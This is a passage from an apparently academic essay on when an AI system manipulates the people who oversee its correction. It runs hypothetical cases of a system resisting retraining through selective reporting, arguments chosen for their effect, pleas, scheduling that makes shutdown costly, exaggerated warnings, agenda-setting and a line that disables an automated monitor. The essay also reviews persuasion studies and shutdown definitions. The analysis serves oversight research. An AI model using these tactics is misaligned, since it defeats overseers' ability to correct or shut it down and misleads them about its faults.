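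Anthropic adds separate rules about oversight. Claude may say in the conversation that it disagrees with a correction, propose alternatives, and decline to take part in work it finds unethical. It may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, or resistance to shutdown or retraining. Anthropic also says that Claude should refuse in order to avoid participating, and should not use a refusal as leverage to steer the broader outcome. These rules exclude the threat and the full calendar, however manipulation is defined. Whether they exclude the plea is less certain, because it is unclear when a system's statement about its own wishes counts as accurate, or as relevant to a fault.

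OpenAI puts more weight on the model's aims. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. It also forbids the model to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves. The selected facts clearly break these rules. The learned flattery is harder to classify because the system has no agenda, although OpenAI has a separate rule against sycophancy. Because the rule about agendas refers to users, a company would do well to state that it also protects engineers investigating a fault.

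Anthropic also uses a disclosure test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her. The test catches the case of the tired overseer, and perhaps that of the chosen argument, since few speakers would willingly admit that they would have used a bad argument if it had worked better. A system can also apply the test before it sends anything. But the test relies on the system's own discomfort. A system that cares too much about uninterrupted service may be willing to explain that it described past outages vividly to make Mara worry about them. A system that does not know its manner makes people lenient will not feel uncomfortable about that effect.

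Another kind of disclosure test concerns the person influenced. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, define manipulation but add a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure its degree. An employer could test this experimentally. Suppose 100 overseers read a message from the system, and 70 decide to leave the system alone. Another 100 read the same message with a note explaining how and why the system chose it. If 68 of them leave the system alone, the message's effect hardly depended on concealment. If only 40 do, the effect depended heavily on concealment, or the note itself put them off.

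That second possibility matters for the chosen argument because overseers who learn that a system picked an argument for its effect may distrust it so much that they ignore conclusive logs. The test would then give a high score to a message with sound evidence. The threat would get a low score because there is nothing left to disclose.

### Discretion where judgement is in doubt

All of these approaches lose some precision. To train a system on Cohen's criteria, a developer would need people to score its messages, and they would often disagree. If the cut-off is 5 and one reviewer gives a message 4 while another gives it 6, the first would reward the message and the second would penalise it. The reviewers would also have to guess at several criteria, such as the kind and intensity of the system's intention and whether Mara is a pawn in a larger plan.

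A system trained to score well might improve only what reviewers can see. It could say that it has a preference, plead less often and use a calmer tone, while choosing its facts as selectively as before. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues similarly switched tactics when they filtered its training data.

A more serious problem is that someone has to use discretion to decide whether an appeal is relevant, whether an omission matters and whether a joke at midnight exploits a tired reader. In most conversations, the system will make these decisions, and a fault that has distorted its values may distort them too. Suppose the system sends Mara's team 200 messages a month, 20 of them borderline, and settles every borderline case in the way that makes retraining less likely. Each message might look defensible to a reviewer who saw only that message, but the system would still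 have steered the team all month.

Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate a model's judgement, but it favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where there is reason to doubt that judgement. A decision about whether to correct the system often meets both conditions, since the overseer is considering it because someone suspects a fault. So it would make sense to apply the short list of fixed rules whenever the system and its overseer are discussing a correction, and to leave more to the system's judgement when it is helping Mara plan a meeting.

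For tactics the list does not cover, the employer could give the discretion to a person instead of the system. The system would have to ask a second overseer before departing from its usual way of reporting, for instance by holding back a result or adding a personal appeal. This would delay some useful messages, and the system would still have to notice that it was departing from its routine. But a reviewer could compare its requests with its logs to find departures it had not reported.

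## Whether a true and sound argument can manipulate an overseer

A reviewer who compares a system's report with its logs can find a result that the system withheld. She would find nothing wrong in the chosen argument case, because the system told Mara everything relevant to her decision, and all of it was true. But the system picked the argument for its effect, and the accounts first differ on whether that can be manipulation. On some accounts, a sound argument, meaning one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, can never manipulate anyone. On others, it can if the speaker chose it for the wrong reason.

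### The case for each answer

People who answer no can point out that Mara has a good reason to think the fault report was mistaken, and that she can check this reason against the logs. If she later learned how the system had picked the argument, she could look at the logs again and would reach the same conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues report a standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it respects a person's capacity for reason. They accept that it can still turn out badly. For example, good arguments might lead someone to give a child a nutritious meal when he has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. That would be bad luck, and nobody would say he was manipulated.

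A practical argument also supports this answer. If overseers penalised a system for sending conclusive logs with the wrong motive, the system might learn to withhold them.

Gorin argues the opposite. Claudia Mills claims that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, and that they pass off bad reasons as good. Gorin points out that the first claim can be true of someone when the second isn't, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, and then he has no bad reason to disguise. If indifference to the quality of his reasons is what makes him a manipulator, he is still one when the truth suits him.

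In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism so that Jacques will end his life, and he does. James doesn't lie to Jacques or confuse him. A defender of sound arguments can reply that James relied on Jacques's existing mistake about what would follow if there were no God. Even if the arguments for atheism were sound, they gave Jacques no good reason to die.

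A system could rely on a mistake of Mara's in the same way. Suppose she put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent before the report arrived and at 50 per cent afterwards. Logs that prove the report worthless should bring her back to 10 per cent. But if she tends to regard a system as cleared once it has answered a complaint, her estimate may drop to nearly zero. A system that knew this could send her a flawless proof that the report is worthless so that she makes this mistake. Most accounts give grounds to condemn that, because Mara ends up with an unjustified belief and the system intended her to.

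### Three results out of four

Selective reporting also relies on a mistaken inference, and in the selected facts case we can calculate the size of the mistake. Suppose Mara starts at even odds that the system is faulty, and will retrain it if the probability of a fault exceeds 30 per cent. The system has taken four tests. Three results are favourable, and each halves the odds of a fault. The fourth is unfavourable and multiplies the odds by six. Mara converts odds into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

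| What Mara sees | Odds of a fault | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four results | 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ × 6 = 0.75 | 0.75 / 1.75 = 43% | Retrain |
| The three favourable results, taken as complete | 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125 | 0.125 / 1.125 = 11% | Leave alone |

The system has reversed her decision, and every statement it made was true.

This does not yet prove that a sound argument can manipulate. The three results support a figure of 11 per cent only if no other results matter, and that unstated premise is false. Someone who thinks that sound arguments never manipulate can therefore still object to the report as a misrepresentation of the evidence. If a deductive argument is valid and its premises are true, no omitted fact can make its conclusion false. But arguments about whether a system is faulty usually weigh evidence instead, and one more result can overturn them, so Mara has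 to ask whether an argument is complete as well as whether its claims are true.

A complete argument need not include every result. If the fourth result had only doubled the odds, all four would have given odds of 0.25, a probability of 20 per cent, and Mara would have left the system alone either way. Omitting it would have made her overconfident but would not have changed what she did.

A single omission could be an oversight, but the cost of a habit of omission is easy to work out. The figures above fit four independent tests of the same kind, each of which a faulty system fails 6 times in 11 and a sound system once in 11. If Mara sees every result, she leaves a system alone only when it passes all four tests, which a faulty system manages about 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose that systems report only their passes and she takes these as complete. Two passes are then enough to satisfy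 her, and a faulty system gets at least two about 62 per cent of the time. (Full reporting has a cost too, since it leads her to retrain about 32 per cent of sound systems. She accepts that cost when she sets her threshold as low as 30 per cent.)

### The message and the policy that selected it

The chosen argument has no such gap. We can suppose that the logs prove the fault report came from a broken test, that the system left nothing out, and that Mara infers no more than the logs prove. A reviewer could then object only to the system's policy, the rule that determines what it would send in each situation. This system's policy is to send whatever is most likely to prevent retraining. The reviewer can examine it by asking whether the system would have sent a bad argument if that had been more likely to work. The answer may reveal a serious problem with the policy even if nothing is wrong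 with the message.

Mara may lose nothing when a bad policy produces a good argument. If she reads the logs herself and understands them, the proof is as good as if a colleague had found it, and she makes the right decision about the fault report for the right reason.

Mara is worse off if the logs are too technical for her to check and she has only the system's word that the report was mistaken. An honest system might say this 90 per cent of the time when it is sound and 5 per cent of the time when it is faulty. If Mara starts at even odds, hearing it should lower her estimate of a fault to about 5 per cent. A system trying to avoid retraining might say it 90 per cent of the time in either case, so hearing it should leave her estimate at 50 per cent. The statement may be true in both cases, but from the second system it is no evidence about whether there is a fault. If Mara trusts that system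 and the statement is true, she is right only by luck.

Most overseers can check some of what a system tells them, but these checks protect them less if the system selects arguments for their effect. Suppose Mara's checks catch nine flawed arguments in ten. That is good protection against accidental flaws. But if a system drafts twenty flawed arguments, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past her, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one would (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). If the system can also predict which one, it can present only that one, and her checks will rarely stop it. An argument that passes her checks is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a system that selects for effect, even if the argument is sound.

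A bad policy can also mislead Mara about how the system will behave later. After ten sound arguments, she may decide that the system is honest and stop opening the logs. If it sent sound arguments only because she was opening the logs, it will start sending worse ones when she stops. In Gorin's example, a man gives good advice for two months because he plans to exploit the resulting trust with a lie. The system in the chosen argument case has no such plan, but Mara's trust in it is just as misplaced.

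It therefore seems best to judge the argument and the policy separately. Mara can act on the argument because it is a good one, and still count the policy as a fault in the system. Gorin might object that sending a message is an action, and that an action done from a manipulative policy is manipulative. That is a natural way to use the word, but someone who applies it only to the policy can agree with him about everything that happened and what Mara should do next, so the disagreement has little practical importance.

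### Selecting replies for their effect

Researchers have built something close to a system that chooses arguments for their effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models set up to change their minds. In one method, a model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The second model had been trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, whether or not the replies were true. When the researchers applied this method to two open Llama models, it increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

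Nobody could detect a drop of that size by reading one conversation. If about 80 per cent of claims are accurate to begin with, a reviewer would have to check roughly 5,000 claims from each version of the model to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the difference. The average conversation in these experiments contained fewer than six. Most of the replies the second model selected were probably no worse than the ones it passed over, so a reviewer judging them one at a time would have found little to object to, and the drop in accuracy appeared only in the average.

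The experiments also compared eight strategies for instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of professionals. But accuracy tended to fall in the most persuasive conditions. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

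The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. A reviewer who fact-checked a transcript could catch such errors, given enough time, but she would still approve a report that included only the three favourable results out of four, because fact-checking tests only what a message includes.

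Later experiments suggest why the number of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching did not close the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. This restriction reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent.

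Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations but cannot tell which is correct. Each claim might add some weight, in which case the AI persuades much as a good advocate does, although false claims seem to add weight too. A longer list might also be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. If so, even a list of true and relevant claims would persuade partly by its length. Someone who thinks that true claims cannot manipulate would then have to explain why this effect is harmless.

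The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that it had lied or made things up, so a reviewer would learn little by asking Mara whether a message seemed honest. Unlike people in an online survey, Mara can open the logs. But if each claim takes ten minutes to check, 37 claims will take her more than six hours and 12 will take two, so a limit on the length of reports about a correction could help her a good deal. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but Mara's decision is due on Friday, so she cannot count on it wearing off in time.

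### What manipulative wording reveals

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success, so looking for manipulative wording instead of false claims may not be a reliable check for a reviewer. The study ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, who first gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side.

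In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

The table compares the odds of each outcome with the odds among people who read the cards. A figure above 1 means the outcome was more likely after talking to the model. In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to use the tactics, and the second is for the model given only the goal.

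| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 46 per cent switched after talking to the model that had only a goal, compared with 31 per cent after reading the cards. The model was most effective in finance. In health it often did no better than the cards, and without the tactics it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

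In the policy conversations, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses from the model told to use them and in 8.8 per cent from the model given only the goal, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Some tactics may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, and maligning a group of people with more, although these are only correlations.

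The tactics could still be harmful. In every row of the table, the model told to use them did at least as well as the other, and in health they made a significant difference to both measures of belief. A larger study might find that they help slightly in public policy too. But a model can evidently change people's minds about as well with few recognisable tactics as with many, so a transcript without any of them is weak evidence that nobody was manipulated.

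The list of tactics is also too short for Mara's purposes. It covers false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception, but not the omission of a result, so the automated judge would flag neither the selected facts nor the chosen argument. Even for tactics on the list, the judge was reliable only in clear cases. It was right in 94.8 per cent of those, but agreed with human raters in only 57.3 per cent of difficult ones.

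Wording is a poor guide, so a reviewer might look at how a message affects people's choices. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. A reviewer can apply this test without evidence of the system's intentions, by showing the three favourable results to one group of overseers and all four to another, giving the second group plenty of time, and comparing their decisions. The selected facts would fail this test. The chosen argument would pass, as would any other message that leads people to the choice they would have made with full information, however the system chose it. The sincere false forecast would probably fail, although many people would call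 it an honest mistake. Tarsney counts information as available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet, so an employer would have to add the system's private records. He also concedes that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he would train other AI systems to flag misleading statements and supply the missing context.

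### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Evidence could show whether Mara received the whole case, how the system chose its argument, and whether overseers make worse decisions when systems choose arguments for their effect. But no experiment can settle whether the word "manipulation" should apply to a faultless message from a bad policy.

A reviewer needs a list of every test, kept where the system cannot edit it, to check whether the case was complete. Ideally, she would also have the drafts the system rejected, to see how it chose its argument. The selection method that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025 could supply these drafts, because it produces a dozen or more replies and predicts the effect of each. If the system passed over an accurate draft for a less accurate one with a higher score, she would have direct evidence of its policy. Most models don't list alternatives, so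 she would usually have to rerun the system in altered situations.

A controlled experiment could test whether sound arguments that a model selects for effect can harm overseers. Researchers could plant faults in half of a set of systems and ask overseers to decide which to retrain. One group would receive arguments that a model had selected for accuracy, and the other would receive arguments selected for effect. In the early rounds, both groups would see identical sound arguments and should do equally well. If the second group missed more faults in later rounds, perhaps because they had learned to trust the model and stopped checking, the sound arguments selected for effect would have harmed them. If they did as well as the first group for as long as they could open the logs, checking would be enough protection, and overseers would have less reason to worry about why a system sent a sound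 argument. The persuasion experiments cannot answer this question because their participants gave opinions about policies, funds and supplements, with no planted faults to miss.

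## Wronging an overseer and weakening correction

An experiment with planted faults would measure how well overseers correct AI systems, whereas philosophers who define manipulation usually want to explain why it is wrong to manipulate a person. The two concerns often overlap, since lying to an overseer wrongs her and also makes her worse at finding faults. But a system could also weaken correction without wronging anyone, or wrong an overseer without weakening correction. A ban based on only one of these concerns will therefore miss some behavior that the other covers.

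### Harm, autonomy and the choice that remains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some manipulation benefits its target, and that few if any philosophers think harm to the target fully explains why manipulation is wrong. Mara may suffer no harm when a system tricks her into leaving it alone. She goes home on time, and any harm falls on the customers, who will get wrong invoices if the system is faulty.

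A more popular explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions according to her values. This explains why a well-meant trick can still be wrong. But sometimes manipulation seems to support autonomy. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that Irving undermines her autonomy briefly but protects it overall. That would explain why he may be justified and why it would still have been better to find another way.

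Sarah Buss made a more basic objection in 2005. A manipulator typically relies on the target to make a choice, so in Buss's view manipulation does not take that choice away or undermine the target's autonomy. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation. People manipulate and deceive one another all the time, often harmlessly, and she thinks romantic love may even require it.

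Martin and Strudler (2012) reply with the case of Cordelia, who falls in love with a man after he deceives her about himself. They argue that her choice does not express her deepest values, although she thinks it does, because only a very different man could have realised those values.

Mara is in a similar position if she leaves a system alone to protect her customers, and the system has hidden a fault that will hurt them. Even if Buss is right and Mara's autonomy is intact, her employer has no working check on the system. The employer gave her the decision so that it would depend on whether the system has a fault, and her choice can be entirely her own without depending on the fault.

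### When the system does the weighing

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A more common view is that it is presumptively wrong. In Marcia Baron's version of this view, the presumption doesn't apply in some cases, such as a feint in a game, and is outweighed in others, such as the interrogation about the hidden bomb.

Unlike the interrogator, whose judgement nobody doubts, Mara's system is under review. Suppose overseers review 100 systems, half of them faulty, and each system may manipulate them only if it is certain that correction would be a disaster. Ten sound systems become certain, as do 15 faulty ones whose faults have distorted their estimates of harm. If the manipulation always works, 15 of the 25 decisions it changes, or 60 per cent, protect a system that needed correction. Requiring more certainty might not help, because a system can be as confident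 in a distorted estimate as in an accurate one.

Successful manipulation also makes the error harder to find. If the interrogator is wrong about the bomb, his superiors can find out and discipline him. But a system that is wrong about retraining and talks Mara out of it stays in service and gives her the same distorted estimates for her next decision.

The exception for games is safer because people can agree on it beforehand. For example, Mara's employer might ask a system to try to fool her in a training exercise. The system would then be following its overseers' rule rather than deciding for itself whether the stakes justified an exception.

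### A calendar that wrongs nobody

In Rudinow's hospital example, the rules obliged a psychiatrist to admit a malingerer who had not fooled her. The Encyclopedia describes his tactic as "gaming the system". In 1986 the political scientist William Riker wrote a book about such tactics, including gerrymandering and strategic voting, and described them as "structuring the world so you can win".

The case of the full calendar has the same structure. Suppose that on Monday, retraining the system would take Mara's service offline for four quiet hours. The system then moves 3,000 supplier payments to Thursday night, so that retraining it by Friday would delay them. Mara's manager has put the system in charge of the calendar, the payments have to go out sometime, and Thursday suits the suppliers. It is hard to say whom this wrongs. Mara has no false beliefs, she is no worse off, and she may still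 retrain the system if she is willing to delay the payments. But she will probably put off the retraining, and the system can do the same thing next week.

If the system wrongs the company by misusing its authority over the calendar, the misuse is that it makes correction harder. We would therefore need to know what weakens correction before we could identify the wrong.

Changing someone's surroundings can also deceive her. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, and the Encyclopedia uses this example to show that manipulating a person is hard to distinguish from manipulating her situation. For overseers, it helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the target learned everything. Othello would stop suspecting his wife, but the psychiatrist already knew that the man was faking and still had to admit him. Similarly, telling Mara why the payments are due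 on Thursday would not change the due date. Requiring the system to disclose its influence therefore gives her little protection here, unless she or someone else can also change the schedule.

### More correction, but worse

The exaggerated warning is the opposite case, in which the system wrongs the overseer, on most accounts, without weakening correction. It deceives Mara, and she goes ahead with the correction. If corrigibility required only that systems never obstruct correction, it would allow a system to tell any number of lies in favour of correction.

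A system can make correction worse even while prompting more of it. Suppose Mara's team has time to retrain two systems a week. A sound system that frightens her into retraining it with an exaggerated warning may take the place of a faulty one, which then runs for another week. If she discovers the exaggeration, she may also take the next warning less seriously, even if it is accurate. Her employer needs correction to follow the evidence about faults, and a system can interfere with that by prompting unneeded correction as well as by avoiding needed correction.

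### Consent, committees and AI overseers

Consent can remove the wrong to an overseer without removing the damage to correction. Suppose Mara knows that a warm manner tends to make her lenient, but asks the system for one because she finds the work less tiring that way. If she later overlooks a fault, she can hardly complain that the system wronged her, but the fault remains. She may not be entitled to give up protection against this influence on her customers' behalf, just as she may not be entitled to give up accurate test results for them.

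The overseer may also be a committee. Suppose its three members must choose whether to retrain a system, restrict it or leave it alone, and they rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Retrain | Restrict | Leave alone |
| Engineer | Restrict | Leave alone | Retrain |
| Manager | Leave alone | Retrain | Restrict |

The three members vote on two options at a time. If they begin with retraining against restriction, retraining wins by two votes to one, but then loses to leaving the system alone. If they begin with restriction against leaving the system alone, restriction wins, but then loses to retraining. A system that drafts the agenda can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the first vote, even if all three members have full information and vote for what they think best.

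An account that requires a person whose reasoning went wrong would not cover this case, because nobody's did. Greenspan allows for such cases by distinguishing explanations that centre on a wrong to the person manipulated from a broader approach, which also covers group interactions that are themselves objectionable because they involve manipulation. The broader approach fits the committee better, but we would still have to explain why this way of setting an agenda is manipulative and an alphabetical one is not.

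If the overseer is another AI system, it may be impossible to say whether anyone has been wronged. Suppose a monitoring program reads reports from Mara's system and others, and decides which systems to send for retraining. Mara's system adds a line to its report that makes the program mark any report as safe. The monitor no longer works, regardless of whether a program could have autonomy to lose, which philosophers dispute.

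### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt avoid the question of who has been wronged by defining control over shutdown directly. In *Human Control*, they describe an interaction with four steps. The system acts, a human requests shutdown or does not, the system acts again, and it then either shuts down or keeps running. They write H = 0 for a request and S = 0 for shutdown, which includes any other agents that the system has created. U is the value of the outcome to the human, and zero is a neutral outcome. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

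1. **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we suppose someone makes the request, whether or not she would have made it otherwise. A system therefore can't pass by arranging that nobody ever asks.
2. **Vigilance.** The system must ensure that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, the expected value of letting it run is lower than that of shutting it down. She may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.
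3. **Caution.** The expected value of the outcome if the system shuts down is at least zero.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system does not leave the human below the neutral level on average. Whenever letting it run would be worse than stopping it, she asks it to stop and it does. In all other cases, either it runs and the result is at least as good as stopping it, or she stops it unnecessarily. The average result is therefore at least as good as always shutting it down, which is at or above the neutral level given caution.

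The third condition covers a system that makes itself indispensable. Suppose a sound system is worth 4 if it keeps running, a faulty one is worth −10, and shutdown is worth 0. If the chance of a fault is 40 per cent on Mara's evidence, letting the system run has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so a vigilant overseer shuts it down. Now suppose the system has arranged things so that shutdown is worth −5. Running is now the better option, so Mara can leave the system on without any lapse in vigilance. The system would also be obedient, but it would fail the test of caution.

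Caution only partly covers the full calendar. Suppose letting the system run is worth 1 and shutting it down is worth 2, perhaps because a better replacement is ready. A vigilant overseer would shut it down. The system then schedules work so that shutdown is worth only 0.5, and she leaves it on. Since 0.5 is above zero, the system has met all three conditions, although it changed her decision by making shutdown worse. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) paraphrases caution as the condition that shutdown is never harmful, but the definition requires only that shutdown does no harm on average, measured from the neutral level. To exclude the full calendar, an employer would have to compare the value of shutdown with its value if the system had left the schedule alone.

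The definition is stricter about influence on the shutdown request itself. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot threaten, deceive, or withhold information to avoid shutdown. They do not require evidence of intent. If the learned flattery led Mara to overlook evidence that called for shutdown, the system would fail the test of vigilance even though it did not aim to influence her decision.

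But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition allows manipulation about other matters. A system could influence someone's mood, her preferences or her instructions on subjects other than shutdown, provided it did enough good to compensate. In their example, it cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. The definition might therefore allow the exaggerated warning, since a vigilant overseer may shut systems down more often than necessary.

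Carey and Everitt also show that a system can make good shutdown decisions without being under its user's control. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down in every case where it should, so the results are good. But if she came to care only about whether it obeyed her, the expected value of its behaviour would fall to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A system that manipulates its overseers whenever it judges this to be for the best has the same defect, since the results depend on its being right about what they want.

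The definition is hard to use mainly because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, meaning what she really values. Carey and Everitt point out that developers who knew this function could build a system to maximise it, and would have little need for shutdown instructions. A reviewer who doesn't know the function can't say for certain whether Mara should have requested shutdown. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, or training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. It is unclear whether these would be good enough, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

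Vigilance also depends on the overseer. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the system and a particular human, so the same system could be shutdown instructable with Mara but not with a colleague who skims its reports. An overseer who shuts everything down counts as perfectly vigilant, but she would get little use out of the system.

### Neither preventing nor causing

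Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states a simpler condition. An agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In his model, someone presses the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower this probability to f by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to h by trying to cause it. Thornley says that either attempt challenges human control.

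He proves that, under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. He also shows that agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up.

Thornley's condition, if applied to retraining, rules out the exaggerated warning as well as the threat. It also rules out the full calendar if the system arranged it to avoid retraining, and a reviewer does not have to show that this wronged anyone.

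Good information can also make retraining less likely. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Mara will retrain the system if she doesn't see the logs, and a 5 per cent chance if she does. If lowering the probability were enough to count as prevention, the system could not show her the sound argument without violating the condition. Thornley's word "try" avoids this result. A system that reports every broken test to the people who rely on it is not trying to prevent retraining, even if its reports have that effect. The system in the chosen argument case sends the same logs to try to prevent retraining, so it violates the condition.

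But the plea also violates the condition, because the system is asking Mara not to retrain it. An honest objection would violate it too if the system raised the objection in the hope of changing her mind. This is a serious drawback for overseers who want to hear a system's reasons. They could let it record objections in a routine report, but a reviewer would then again have to judge the system's intentions, by deciding whether it was trying to inform them or stop them.

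Thorstad keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them. He does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to a catastrophe. His conditions apply only in specified circumstances, and his paper is about existential catastrophes, so most of what happens to Mara falls outside its scope.

He has a good reason for dropping the second half. A system that discovers it is about to delete a hospital's records should raise the alarm and try to get someone to stop it, and a strict reading of Thornley's condition would forbid the attempt. But without the ban on causing shutdown, the remaining conditions don't exclude a false alarm. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes a design that goes further by making shutdown the system's main goal, and compares it to a pressure valve. A weak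 system can't bring about its own shutdown and does useful work instead, while one that can defeat its containment shuts itself down. For such a system, though, frightening its overseers into shutting it down might be easier than defeating its containment.

Unlike the exaggerated alarm, the honest one matches the system's evidence. The trickery account captures this difference, but neither the ban on causing shutdown nor removing that ban does.

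Developers could also try to remove the motive for steering. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train simple agents to be neutral between shorter and longer runs. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short game were worth one coin and the long game nine, the agent would collect five on average, though always pressing the button would earn it nine. Thorstad objects to the lost performance. Overseers may worry more that the agent, despite having no preference about how long it runs, still presses the button half the time instead of leaving the decision to someone else.

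### Adding a condition to an account

Some alignment researchers would instead require that a system help its overseers to correct its flaws *freely*. Obstacles as well as lies can make someone less free, so this requirement rules out both the full calendar and the exaggerated warning. It also rules out making every other decision impossible, even if the overseer would have made the same decision anyway. But a manipulated overseer is not free, so anyone applying the requirement already needs to know what manipulation is. If a system gives Mara only relevant facts and can predict exactly what she will do with them, asking whether she decides freely is much the same as asking whether the system has manipulated her.

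An employer therefore can't just replace a philosophical account with a condition of this kind. Thornley's condition needs a way to distinguish informing an overseer from trying to stop her, and Thorstad's doesn't cover the exaggerated warning, so another rule would have to. Carey and Everitt's definition permits manipulation about matters other than correction, but that manipulation may soon affect correction too. They treat each interaction as a snapshot of a longer process. If a system manipulates Mara this month into relying on it for all her test results, she will depend on those results next month when she decides whether to retrain it.

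An account of wrongs to overseers would not be enough by itself either, because it could miss the cases of the calendar, the committee's agenda and the disabled monitor. It seems better to use both a condition on correction, which would govern what the system does to schedules, voting procedures and other safeguards, and an account of manipulation, which would govern what it tells the people who use them. Overseers can apply the condition on correction without deciding whether anyone has been wronged.

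The combination would sometimes forbid influence that makes correction work better. Suppose Mara has stopped reading the system's reports, and the system invents a near miss to make her start again. She becomes more vigilant, and the system may have meant well. The employer should still forbid this, because allowing it would mean relying on the system to judge when a lie is good for oversight. The system could instead tell Mara truthfully that she has not opened its last six reports.
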